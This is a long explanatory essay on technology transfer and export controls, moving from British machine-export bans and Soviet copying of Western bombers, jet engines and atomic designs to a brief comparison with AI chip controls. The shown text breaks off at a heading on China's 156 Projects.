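# Technology Transfer, Catch-Up and Export Controls, from Textile Machines to AI

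## How followers acquire technology and how export controls work

Technology transfer is the movement of equipment, designs or skill from people who can make something to people who cannot yet make it. Most of it is ordinary commerce. France and Prussia imported British industrial technology in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and used it to work out how to build their own. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, Japanese and South Korean firms signed contracts for foreign blueprints, staff exchanges and access to foreign manufacturing. When a technology has military uses, governments often try to stop or slow its transfer. They mainly use export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so.

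A frontier actor is a state, firm or laboratory that can produce the most advanced version of a technology at a given time. A follower is a state, firm or armed group that is behind and acquires technology others already have. The lag is the time between a frontier actor reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. Know-how is the skill needed to make or use a technology, whether or not anyone has written it down.

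### The channels of transfer

A follower can buy finished goods, buy the equipment that makes them, have foreign experts train its workers, copy samples, steal the technology, or hire people who already know the work. Some of these channels pass on much more skill than others.

Suppose a country wants the Spey Mk 202, a Rolls-Royce engine of the 1960s that powered British Phantom fighters. If it buys finished engines, its air force can fly and its mechanics learn to service them, but nobody at home learns to make a turbine blade. If it buys the machine tools, a factory can cut metal more precisely but doesn't learn why the designers chose one shape over another. Engineers can measure a sample engine and analyze its alloys, but they learn much less about the order of operations, the temperatures, or the attempts that failed. Stolen drawings may fill in some of this, but only what somebody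 wrote down. A visiting engineer can correct mistakes as they happen and answer questions the follower did not know to ask, and an engineer the follower hires can stay and keep doing so.

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by a Defense Science Board task force of industry executives and officials advising the Pentagon, gives a similar ranking. Design and manufacturing information that comes with teaching ranks first. It passes on nearly all of current practice in a fairly short time. "Keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose machines, ranks second. Complex products that come with detailed instructions for use or maintenance, such as computers and jet engines, rank third, although this knowledge usually dates from when the maker designed the product. Plain sales of goods pass on little. The task force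 added that a government cannot take back know-how it has released. All this rests more on insiders' experience than on measurement; measured evidence on training comes from Soviet aid to China in the 1950s.

China tried several of these channels at once with the real Spey. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) describes what happened after the Xian Aero-Engine Company agreed in 1975 to produce the engine under licence. The company acquired lathes, milling and broaching machines and new test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines, four from parts made in Xian and the rest from Rolls-Royce kits. The Chinese side expected to take a few samples apart and copy them. This baffled Rolls-Royce's advisers, who thought a factory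 had to build engines in series to master them. The Chinese hosts kept the advisers out of the production halls and came to their hotels to ask questions.

The copying failed, and in 1980 Rolls-Royce declined a Chinese proposal to develop a new version together. Progress came only after a joint factory for engine parts opened in 1996 and Rolls-Royce sold China another 90 reconditioned Speys in 2001, reportedly with permission to build the engine under licence. China certified its own version, the Qinling, in 2003 and began serial production in the late 2000s. The effort took nearly three decades, longer than Western and Russian firms need to develop a new generation of military engine.

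The company had samples, machines and some training early on, so supply was not the bottleneck. It is harder to say how much of the delay came from how the company went about learning, because Chinese engine makers were also short of money. One earlier jet engine received 150 million yuan over twenty years, about 5 per cent of the budget of a comparable Western programme, and the state gave nuclear weapons and missiles priority for resources.

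### The advantage of backwardness and its limits

A follower seems to have the easier job, because somebody else has already paid for the invention, made the expensive mistakes and shown that it works. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron built a theory of industrialisation around this "advantage of backwardness". Marx had claimed that the advanced country shows the less developed one a picture of its own future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth. Germany broadly followed England's road, but starting late often led countries to grow at a different speed and by different means. They could begin with recent machinery instead of working through each earlier kind. Where they lacked private capital, skilled labour or technical ability, they found substitutes, which the state often provided, as Fishlow (2003) explains in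 *Alexander Gerschenkron*.

Gerschenkron wrote only about countries that eventually industrialised. Being behind is clearly not enough for a country to catch up. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) point out in *Technology and Economic Development* that poorer countries lagged in using the telegraph, the telephone and the internet, although each was available to borrow.

One reason is tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a cyclist, who knows how to stay upright but usually cannot explain how, and may ride perfectly well with a quite wrong theory of it. An instructor's words always leave a gap that the pupil has to close by trying. Medical students can read lists of symptoms, but they learn to recognise a disease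 at the bedside. Polanyi thought the same held in factories. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, quotes a passage in which he found "unspecifiable know-how" even in the making of cloth and steel, where it affects both efficiency and product quality.

A follower may therefore be unable to make a product even with a complete set of drawings, and the missing knowledge is often best transferred through people. After the Soviet collapse, China recruited hundreds of Russian defence scientists and engineers, according to Cheung and colleagues. Some scholars go further and argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy. Polanyi's own position was less absolute. He accepted that careful study can identify some of the movements in a skill and that this helps in training, so the unwritten part can shrink, even if it never disappears.

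The other limit is the follower firm's own capacity to absorb technology. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define this as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. Their evidence includes a finding from psychology that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first language. Firms build up this knowledge through their own research, through manufacturing, and by sending staff for advanced training. One brilliant expert who reads the foreign journals is not enough, because the colleagues who have to use the information also need some background. The process is cumulative, so a firm that invests too little early on may be unable to enter a field later.

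Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms, but Cheung and colleagues apply their concept of absorptive capacity to China's arms industry. They also borrow a distinction from other management scholars between "potential" capacity, the ability to find and understand foreign technology, and "realized" capacity, the ability to turn it into output. In their reading, China was good at finding foreign technology from the 1950s to the 1990s but poor at turning it into output.

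The likely effect of an export control depends partly on the follower's absorptive capacity. If outside help stops before the follower has built up a base of trained people, the damage can last for decades. The Soviet Union stopped training Chinese engineers in 1960, and a 2010 Chinese article counted only five aero-engine experts in China's academy of engineering, most of them retired. But if the follower already has a base, a control may push it to do more of its own research, which by Cohen and Levinthal's argument makes it better at using whatever foreign knowledge still gets through.

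### The parts of an export control

Every export control system begins with a control list, which describes items by their technical features. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, is an understanding among 35 supplier states that dates from 1987. Its list includes any complete missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with major parts, many goods that have both civil and military uses, and related software and "technology". Héau and Brockmann (2024), in *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, explain that technology here means either technical data, such as blueprints, formulas and manuals, or technical assistance, which covers instruction, training and working knowledge. Technical assistance therefore often includes what Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

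An exporter generally needs a licence to send a listed item abroad. Officials consider the item, the end user (who will receive it) and the end use (what the recipient will do with it). The missile regime's members have agreed to refuse licences for the most dangerous items in all but exceptional cases, and never to export the factories that make them. They decide case by case on less dangerous items, with a strong presumption of refusal if the goods are going into a system for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

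End-use rules are vulnerable to diversion, in which a controlled item passes from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. A buyer may sign a statement promising civilian use and then break the promise. The Defense Science Board task force thought such statements had some value for products, if a government could punish violations, but none for know-how. An inspector can at least look for a machine, but nobody can check which projects an engineer's training is helping.

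Lists also go out of date, and buyers can order goods that fall just below a listed threshold. The catch-all clause therefore extends the licence requirement to unlisted items in certain circumstances. Under the missile regime's version, added in 2003, an exporter needs a licence if the government tells it that a shipment may be meant for a weapons delivery system. An exporter who knows of such a purpose has to notify the authorities. In practice, governments depend heavily on their intelligence services to apply the clause, especially when the transfer is an email or a conversation and doesn't go through customs.

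American law also treats giving controlled know-how to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The case of 3D Systems, which prints parts to order for aerospace customers, shows how easily a firm can get into trouble. American authorities alleged that between 2012 and 2019 it emailed controlled design files to a subsidiary in China, partly to obtain price quotes, backed the emails up on a server in Germany, and let an Indian and a British citizen see controlled files, all without the required licences. They alleged 151 violations in total, and the company accepted penalties of up to $27 million. Héau and Brockmann found no sign in the documents that anyone had meant to help a missile programme. They also warn that most publicly known cases are American, partly because American law covers more and American authorities prosecute and publicise more. The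 number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to where know-how leaks.

Export controls are hard to apply to universities because the missile regime exempts basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. In 2015 Norway expelled a professor at the University of Agder over work on hypersonic aircraft with a Chinese doctoral student and researchers in China. A district court overturned the expulsion, ruling that the work was basic research, but the appeal court held that it was applied research and that the transfer happened through the collaboration itself, not the published articles. This reasoning is close to Polanyi's view of how people acquire a skill.

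Export controls achieve little if the follower can buy the same thing from another country, so suppliers try to agree on common rules. These agreements tend to be loose. The missile regime decides by consensus, its decisions bind members politically but not legally, and each state writes its own version into national law. Many members have no rule on deemed exports. The 1976 task force had similar worries about CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Communist countries. It called CoCom's agreement vital but still advised Washington to keep the most critical know-how at home instead of relying on allies to guard it.

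### Speed, direction and the problem of measurement

Export controls can change how fast a follower catches up and what it works on. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 CIA assessment, based on classified Soviet documents, that stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research by up to two years for a project at an advanced stage and up to five years for one at an early stage. If that is right, perfectly tight controls would have delayed research on each project by at most that much. The CIA had some reason to stress the threat, and its estimates don't include the time a factory then needed to make the weapon.

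A state that cannot buy a military technology can put money and engineers into developing it at home, obtain it by subterfuge, or do both. The result is often substitution, in which the follower replaces a denied import with its own product or another supplier's. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research, Development*, finds that China's makers of conventional weapons relied on foreign models from the early 1950s into the present century, while its nuclear and missile programmes, shut off from outside help, developed more independently. This contrast suggests that isolation encouraged independent development, but the nuclear and missile programmes were also the leadership's first priority, so isolation alone does not explain the difference.

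A control's effect on speed is hard to measure even in a simple case, although it looks like the easier effect to measure because it is counted in years. Suppose a follower needs a special machine and a trained workforce before it can start making an engine, and an export control makes it wait three years for the machine, which it could otherwise have at once.

| Years until the workforce is ready | Production starts without the control | Production starts with the control | Time lost |
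|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Now | Year 3 | 3 years |
| 2 | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
| 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 | None |

The three-year delay sets production back by three years only if the follower is otherwise ready to start immediately. If training workers takes *w* years, the control delays production by max(3, *w*) − *w* years, which is zero when training takes three years or more. An outsider who knows only that production began in year three cannot tell whether the control delayed it by three years or by one. That depends on when the workers were ready, which followers seldom publish.

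The table also assumes that workers can train while they wait for the machine. If they can learn only on the machine itself, their four years of training begin in year three and production starts in year seven instead of year four, so the control delays production by the full three years. This may be more realistic for skills that people learn mainly by practice, unless the follower can find an older machine to practise on.

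The answer also changes as the follower learns. The wait for a denied machine did not hold up the first engine, because the workforce was still in training. If the next engine needs another denied machine and the workers are ready for it, that engine will be delayed by three years. By then, though, the follower may have engineers who can build the machine themselves. If they manage it in two years, the delay falls to two years and the follower no longer needs the foreign supplier for that machine.

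## Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines, 1719–1843

Between 1719 and 1843 Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by punishing people who recruited skilled British workers for foreign factories and, later, by also banning the export of many machines. This is the earliest well-documented attempt to control both know-how and equipment. The purpose was mostly commercial. Adam Smith explained in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* that governments discouraged exports of the "instruments of trade" so that their own workmen could undersell other nations. There was also a strategic purpose. *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites, points out that other countries wanted cannon of British quality and that knowledge of shipbuilding and sailcloth had naval uses.

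### The laws

The 1719 act followed a recruiting drive by John Law, a Scottish financier in France, who had brought 200 to 300 British people to France, including wives and apprentices. Under the act, anyone who enticed an artisan abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A second offence meant a year in prison and whatever fine the court chose. Artisans already working abroad had six months to come home after a warning from a British ambassador or consul, and those who stayed away could no longer inherit land in Britain or receive a legacy.

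Parliament widened the bans in 1750, making it a crime to recruit workers from any British manufacture for work abroad and prohibiting exports of tools for making wool and silk cloth. Acts of the 1770s and 1780s added equipment for cotton, linen and calico printing, then metalworking tools and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. By the end of the century a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and an exporter of machinery risked a £200 fine, a year in prison and the loss of the goods. The bans always had exceptions. Parliament let manufacturers export some of the cards used to comb out fibres, to reduce unemployment, and Boulton and Watt regularly exported steam engines during the wars with France.

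In 1824 Parliament repealed the ban on emigration. Joseph Hume, a radical MP, had argued that a gentleman could spend his whole fortune in France, while a poor man could not take his skill where it earned most. Textile manufacturers fought successfully to keep the ban on exporting machines, but from 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports case by case. It refused only about 10 per cent of the 2,098 applications it received up to 1843, though it scrutinised machines bound for Europe or the United States more closely than those for Egypt or New Zealand. William Gladstone, then president of the Board, proposed full repeal in 1843. The Commons backed the bill by 96 votes to 18, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

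### Enforcement at the ports

In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) examined the Board of Trade's records and found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge.

The ban on emigrating artisans was hard to enforce. About 100,000 emigrants left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812, and port officers had no good way to tell a skilled spinner from a labourer. Emigrants could also lie. Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked how he had got out of England without swearing a false oath, he answered with a line from the satirist Samuel Butler, to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it. Officials sometimes tried to induce artisans to stay. When unemployed arms workers in Birmingham wanted to take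 their tools to America in 1812, the Board of Trade suggested that the government find them contracts at home.

Machines are easier to spot than skills, but British customs was set up to catch imports. Gladstone told the Commons that an officer could still seize smuggled brandy after it had passed the port, but not a machine that had left the country. Britain had no general system of export duties, so nobody examined every outgoing parcel, and Gladstone thought the country would never pay for the staff to do it. Exporters took machines apart and sent the pieces separately. If customs seized some of the parts, the owner might buy them back for a nominal sum and export them. Lord Dalhousie told the House of Lords that one witness had claimed he could export Edinburgh Castle this way.

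Much of the smuggling was barely hidden. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's article, describes heavy machinery being loaded illegally at major ports and insurance being sold against discovery. In 1824 smugglers reportedly charged 15 to 20 per cent on machines for northern France. In 1833 Gravener Henson, a spokesman for Nottingham's textile workers, toured the ports and seized machinery that a London merchant was shipping to France, but the merchant sued him and won.

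The rules also worked against each other. After 1824 a mechanic could emigrate freely but could not take the spinning machine he knew how to build. Hume said it would be wiser to send the machines abroad and keep the workmen. Exporters could legally ship steam engines, models and many machine tools. The list of banned machines covered old designs and missed valuable new ones, a weakness modern control lists share. Licensing created another loophole, because an exporter could split a large order into pieces and ship them in instalments, and customs officers struggled to check that the pieces matched the licensed machine.

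Opponents of repeal proposed monitoring the machine-makers. Charles Hindley, whose constituents were largely cotton spinners, conceded that customs houses might not stop the trade, but said the government could require machine-makers to hand in regular lists of what they built. Lord Stanhope wanted them to report their customers too, which resembles the end-user checks in modern licensing systems. Parliament never tried this, so the record shows that port searches failed, but it is harder to say whether every kind of export ban would have.

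Britain did enforce these laws. The historian J. R. Harris found French industrial spies who were plainly afraid of arrest, and some of the workers they had recruited went to jail. In 1799 a British court tried the associates of Lieven Bauwens, a businessman accused of luring workers to France by telling them they were going to Hamburg.

### Spinning machines in America

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy 1973) traces how spinning machinery reached the Philadelphia region. The jenny, a hand-powered machine that spins many threads at once, arrived first. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and had built the first known jenny in Philadelphia by the following spring. In April 1775 a local magazine printed a picture and description of another jenny, by Christopher Tully, which improved on the design patented in Britain in 1770.

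In 1783 a spinning mule arrived in Philadelphia from England. It was more complicated than the jenny and could spin finer thread. Hague had built a jenny, but he could not put the mule together even with the machine in front of him. Jeremy uses this episode to argue that a new technology needed a mechanic who already understood it.

Drawings and descriptions of machines were also incomplete. In 1790 William Pollard applied for an American patent on a version of Richard Arkwright's water frame, which stretches cotton between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the last, before a spindle twists it into yarn. Arkwright's design had four pairs of rollers. Pollard's seems to have had two, which would have severely limited how far it could stretch the cotton. But it included an English improvement of 1772 that spread the yarn evenly along the bobbin. Pollard apparently had good information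 about the winding but poor information about the stretching, which was what made the machine valuable.

Samuel Slater succeeded where Pollard's design fell short. He had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill and decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a reward to another immigrant, John Hague. He landed in New York in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he had Arkwright-type machines spinning in Rhode Island for the merchant Moses Brown. By the traditional account he carried no drawings. But he had worked with the whole system and knew what good yarn looked like and how to set the machines to produce it, so he could keep correcting a copy until it ran properly.

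By the 1820s it was no longer obvious that a country trying to catch up needed someone like Slater. Witnesses before a parliamentary committee in 1824 disagreed about this. London engineers, led by Henry Maudslay, said that the French could copy the new textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow said that a copyist needed a full-size machine, not just drawings or a model. The Manchester millwright William Fairbairn said the French had obtained English machines but failed to make them work. Jeremy notes that the London men had built little textile machinery, and suspects that Maudslay overrated foreign workshops that did not yet have the precision metal-cutting tools he had developed.

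Jeremy thinks the transfer had two stages. A follower first needs an experienced mechanic to get a new system running. Once local people have adopted and adapted it, they can pick up later improvements from drawings, publications or sample machines. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity, and it implies that a ban on emigration has most of its effect in the first stage.

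### John Holker and the French state

In France the government did much of the recruiting. John Holker was a Manchester cloth finisher who joined the failed Jacobite rebellion of 1745, escaped from prison and ended up in the French army. Still a wanted man, he returned secretly to England in 1751 to find craftsmen, tools and cloth samples for the French crown. *Textile Samples and Industrial Espionage in the 18th century* (Styles, 2022) describes the resulting album of samples, with notes on each one's quality, price, size and method of manufacture. The French state then paid for Holker to set up a cotton works at Rouen and in 1755 made him an inspector general of manufactures. He later helped bring the jenny and the water frame to France.

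Holker found samples easier to get than people. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* quotes his complaint that talented, well-behaved dyers did not readily leave home, and that those who came could not make themselves understood. French employers sometimes dismissed British workers after learning their secrets, which must have made recruitment harder. Harris counted about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800, a small number for a country of that size. In the late 1780s the traveller Arthur Young visited the cotton mill at Louviers, which he considered the most important in France. According to Mathias's *Skills and the Diffusion of Innovations from Britain in the Eighteenth Century* (1975), four Englishmen from Arkwright's mills were running it.

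The iron trade shows more clearly what such workers added. Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster, toured a Welsh ironworks in 1817 as a guest of its owners. British ironmaking was then probably about 35 years ahead of French. From 1820 Dufaud brought over some fifty British workers, mostly puddlers, who refined iron by stirring it in a furnace. He planned to put an able local man beside each one. At a government inquiry later in the decade, he said that his French puddlers still burned more fuel and wasted more iron, so they cost the firm money even at lower wages. The French had started puddling at 22 to 25, whereas the British had learned as children. Dufaud expected the next generation of French workers to be just as good.

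### Delay and lost sales

The bans failed to keep the technology in Britain, but they may have affected when it left. Jeremy's findings for Philadelphia allow a rough comparison.

| Invention | British patent | First firm trace in Philadelphia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1770 | 1775 | 5 years |
| Water frame | 1769 | 1790 | 21 years |
| Device that stops a power loom when the shuttle jams | 1796 | 1814 | 18 years |

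Each gap is at best an upper limit on the delay that the bans caused. The American War of Independence fell in the middle of the second gap, and American mills had to compete with cheap British and Indian cloth, so they often had little reason to adopt the machines quickly. The jenny was also simpler than the other two machines. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if skill was scarce and the laws made it somewhat scarcer. In 1820, jennies still had nearly half of the Philadelphia region's spindles that Jeremy could assign to a type of machine. Some of these jennies were the right choice for wool, but a woollen manufacturer who wanted mules needed the money to buy them and someone who could work them.

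The effect on price is easier to estimate. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers who depended on smuggling had once paid 50 per cent more for machinery than British manufacturers did, but that by 1843 they could buy equally good machines made abroad for 20 to 30 per cent more. He expected repeal to save them only another 5 to 10 per cent, since British machines would still bear carriage and import duties. Opponents of repeal had estimated that machinery accounted for at most 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods, so the saving came to between a quarter and a half of one per cent of that value. By the same reckoning, the old 50 per cent surcharge would have added about 2.5 per cent to the cost of the cloth. Gladstone was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to make the benefit to foreigners look small. The calculation also leaves out losses from waiting for a machine or owning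 one that nobody can run.

British machine-makers lost orders. The mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, complained that the law sacrificed machine-makers to machine users. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was a year of unusual speculation and the five-year average was £146,000. Hume knew of a £100,000 order that went abroad because the maker could not be sure of getting a licence in time. The most telling evidence comes from when Britain relaxed the rules. Machine-makers in Zurich reportedly stopped building cotton machinery because they could not compete with Lancashire, and Belgian makers complained to a minister in their government that British imports were displacing them. These reports reached Parliament through interested parties, but they suggest that the ban had sheltered foreign competitors.

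The Napoleonic Wars and a British emigrant, William Cockerill, got Belgium's machine-making industry started. Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, set up his works in Liège in 1807, when the city was French and Napoleon's blockade kept British goods out. Britain's ban on exporting machines may have given the industry further protection after the war.

### The comparison with AI chips

Britain's bans still come up in arguments about American controls on AI chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, call the British restrictions "wholly unsuccessful" in preventing textile technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. They accept that chip controls raise costs for America's rivals in the short term, but doubt that the resulting performance gap will last long.

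This is fair as a statement about the long run, but it is weak evidence about the next five or ten years, which matter most if AI keeps improving quickly. A modern government can also do far more than the British one could. Smugglers then could buy insurance against discovery, and Britain's consuls seldom managed to identify offenders abroad. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* observes that many foreign firms today take great care to obey American rules because they fear the penalties.

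The goods also differ, because a good mechanic could use a smuggled water frame as a pattern to build more, while a smuggled AI chip adds little beyond its own processing power. A buyer who relies on smuggling therefore has to keep buying smuggled chips.

The British experience is more useful as a warning about what to control. While the bans were in force, the critical know-how moved from individual artisans to teams of specialised machine-builders and then into machine tools. In the 1840s Britain still banned exports of flax-spinning machines but allowed exports of tools that foreigners could use to build their own. American controls avoid this mistake by covering chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

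## Soviet copying of Western weapons and Soviet training of China, 1943–1964

In 1824 British engineers disagreed over whether a foreigner could build a complicated machine with only a sample to work from. In the 1940s the Soviet Union did so twice, first with an American heavy bomber and then with British jet engines. It also built its first atomic bomb partly from information supplied by spies. In the 1950s it sent China machines and people to teach their use, then stopped abruptly in 1960 with much of the work unfinished.

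### The Tu-4 bomber

The Soviet Union had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s but concentrated on smaller aircraft after the German invasion. By spring 1945 it had about 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the USSR*. Washington had refused to supply its newest heavy bomber, the B-29 Superfortress. On 29 July 1944, a damaged B-29 landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria. Two more soon landed and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later let them slip out through Iran but kept the aircraft.

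In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 bomber within two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Tupolev's bureau did this. The staff took one B-29 apart, kept a second for reference and test-flew a third. They measured, weighed and photographed every part, analysed its material and redrew it in metric units, then assigned it to a factory or institute to reproduce. Stalin wanted an exact copy, because a change to one part would force changes to others. This proved impossible even for the sheet metal, because Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to American thicknesses. Engineers instead worked out how strong each part needed to be and chose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet. The finished aircraft still came within one per cent of its target weight.

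The first copy, the Tu-4, left the factory in Kazan in February 1947 and flew in May. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 Tu-4s. Soviet planners had expected no heavy bomber of their own design to enter service before the early 1950s, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from the Canadian museum group Ingenium. Copying probably saved a few years. It also made success more certain, since Tupolev's own design was late and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

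Soviet industry had to develop much of the technology it needed to copy the B-29 as the Tu-4. The B-29's plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were unfamiliar, and the hardest part was an electrical system that used analogue computers to aim the guns by remote control. The Tu-4's engine was a Soviet design, but Soviet industry had spent years building American Wright engines under licence and repeatedly adapting them. China's engine makers had much less such experience when they took apart the Rolls-Royce Spey in the 1970s, which helps explain why they failed to copy from a sample when the Soviets had succeeded.

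Compulsion played a part too. Tupolev had been a prisoner until 1941, and Stalin's security chief, Lavrenti Beria, backed the deadline. Tupolev refused his suppliers' proposals to substitute their own products, partly because Beria might take any change for treason. Factory staff worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

The Tu-4 copied the B-29, which had entered combat in June 1944, so the Soviet fleet of 1950 was about six years behind. By then fast jet fighters could catch such a bomber. The *New York Times* analyst Hanson Baldwin wrote that in the Korean War, Soviet-built MiGs shot down or damaged a B-29 nearly every time they got past the escorts. The project's more lasting benefit may have been to Soviet factories. *Carbon Copy Bomber* credits it with modernising the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to its minor suppliers. This is plausible, given how many suppliers had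 to learn to make something new, though nobody seems to have measured it.

### The British jet engines

A Soviet copy of a British engine powered the MiG-15, the fighter that did so much damage over Korea. In the spring of 1946 Moscow asked to buy Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent engines and the right to manufacture them. Clement Attlee's government refused the manufacturing rights and for some months withheld an export licence for the engines. Moscow pressed, hinting that a refusal could damage relations and end Soviet timber supplies to Britain. In September 1946 the government let Rolls-Royce sell ten Nenes, and in March 1947 it approved fifteen more, the Minister of Supply told the Commons (Hansard 1948). Including 30 Derwents, the Soviet Union bought 55 engines. Britain banned further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union in March 1948, after the last of the 55 had left.

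The official defence was that the Nene was no longer on the secret list, so a refusal would have gone against general export policy. Rolls-Royce was also confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*. But Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned Attlee that the Soviets might be producing copies in as little as three to five years.

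Within about 18 months, Soviet engineers had built exact copies of the Nene and fitted them to early MiG-15s, according to the same Smithsonian magazine article. Air & Space Magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* explains that the prototypes flew with British-made engines and that the Soviet version was ready when mass production began. The fighter had reached Soviet squadrons by October 1949.

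The parties disagreed about how much time the sale had saved the Soviets. Duncan Sandys, a Conservative minister, put it at about two years. His deputy, A. R. W. Low, gave the underlying estimate in a debate recorded in Hansard (1953), saying that Britain's lead in this type of engine had been about five years in 1946 and three or less in 1949. The Labour MP George Wigg replied that the real secret was the "know-how", which no buyer could get from an engine, and that the Soviets might otherwise have developed captured German designs. Low answered that they had an airframe waiting for a fast engine and would hardly have copied the Nene if they had owned anything better. He seems right about that. But both men were seeking party advantage in arguing over a Labour decision, and Low did not explain how anyone had arrived at the five- and three-year figures.

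The record of the Soviet factory that copied the Derwent supports Wigg's point about know-how. Its engineers produced metric drawings fairly quickly but struggled with the turbine blades, which Rolls-Royce made from a nickel-chromium alloy that kept its shape under heat and load. The closest Soviet alloy withstood the heat but slowly stretched, and about 30 per cent of the blades failed inspection. Over about a year and a half, the factory learned by practice most of what Britain had declined to teach. Each engine took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947, 7,900 by November 1948 and about 4,700 by March 1949.

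Soviet engineers then improved on the original. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a closed Senate hearing in 1951 that their version of the Nene was markedly better than the British one and better than any American jet engine of the time. So selling the engines but refusing the manufacturing rights did little to protect Britain's lead. Refusing to sell the engines might have done more. If Sandys's two-year figure is right, the MiG-15 would have reached its squadrons in late 1951 without them and missed the first year of the Korean War.

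It is doubtful that withholding Western engines would have delayed Soviet jet engine development for longer. In the early 1950s the United States tried to stop Britain from exporting Comet airliners with Rolls-Royce's newer Avon engine because it feared that Soviet agents would obtain one. Britain offered safeguards, including security checks on maintenance staff and British custody of spare engines. The Americans thought these too weak, while the British suspected that American aircraft makers wanted time to catch up. The dispute lapsed in 1954 after a series of Comet crashes. In May of that year, Soviet jet bombers flew over Red Square with engines of the same general type as the Avon, and apparently more powerful.

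### Espionage and the atomic bomb

Soviet spies were reporting on Western atomic research before the Soviet project properly began. In March 1943 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to his superior that the material was very important in guiding Soviet research. The best-known source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team and passed on design information until after the war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of an American one, on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and well before most American officials expected it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950.

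Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project range from months to more than two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). The historian David Holloway thinks espionage cut "months or even years", according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of his work (1995). The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together, and History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, a popular account, describes two years as a conservative estimate.

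Many years later, Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said the spies had saved it one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He added that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium at home. Dean had reason to stress the damage and Flerov had reason to play it down, so the overlap between their figures is reassuring, although neither man described a calculation.

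Part of the disagreement is about what held the project up. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium started in June 1948, and the test followed fourteen months later. If the supply of uranium and plutonium set the pace, a stolen bomb design may have saved little time, because the bomb would have had to wait for the material anyway. Early intelligence may also have helped Kurchatov choose which methods to pursue, and that would have sped up production of the material too. However, his scientists had to check the stolen results, which might have been mistaken or planted.

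*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that in 2019 Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb between 1944 and 1946. Older estimates leave him out, but he may not have saved the Soviets much more time if he mostly confirmed what the others had sent. Confirmation was still useful to people who suspected a trick.

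### The 156 Projects in China

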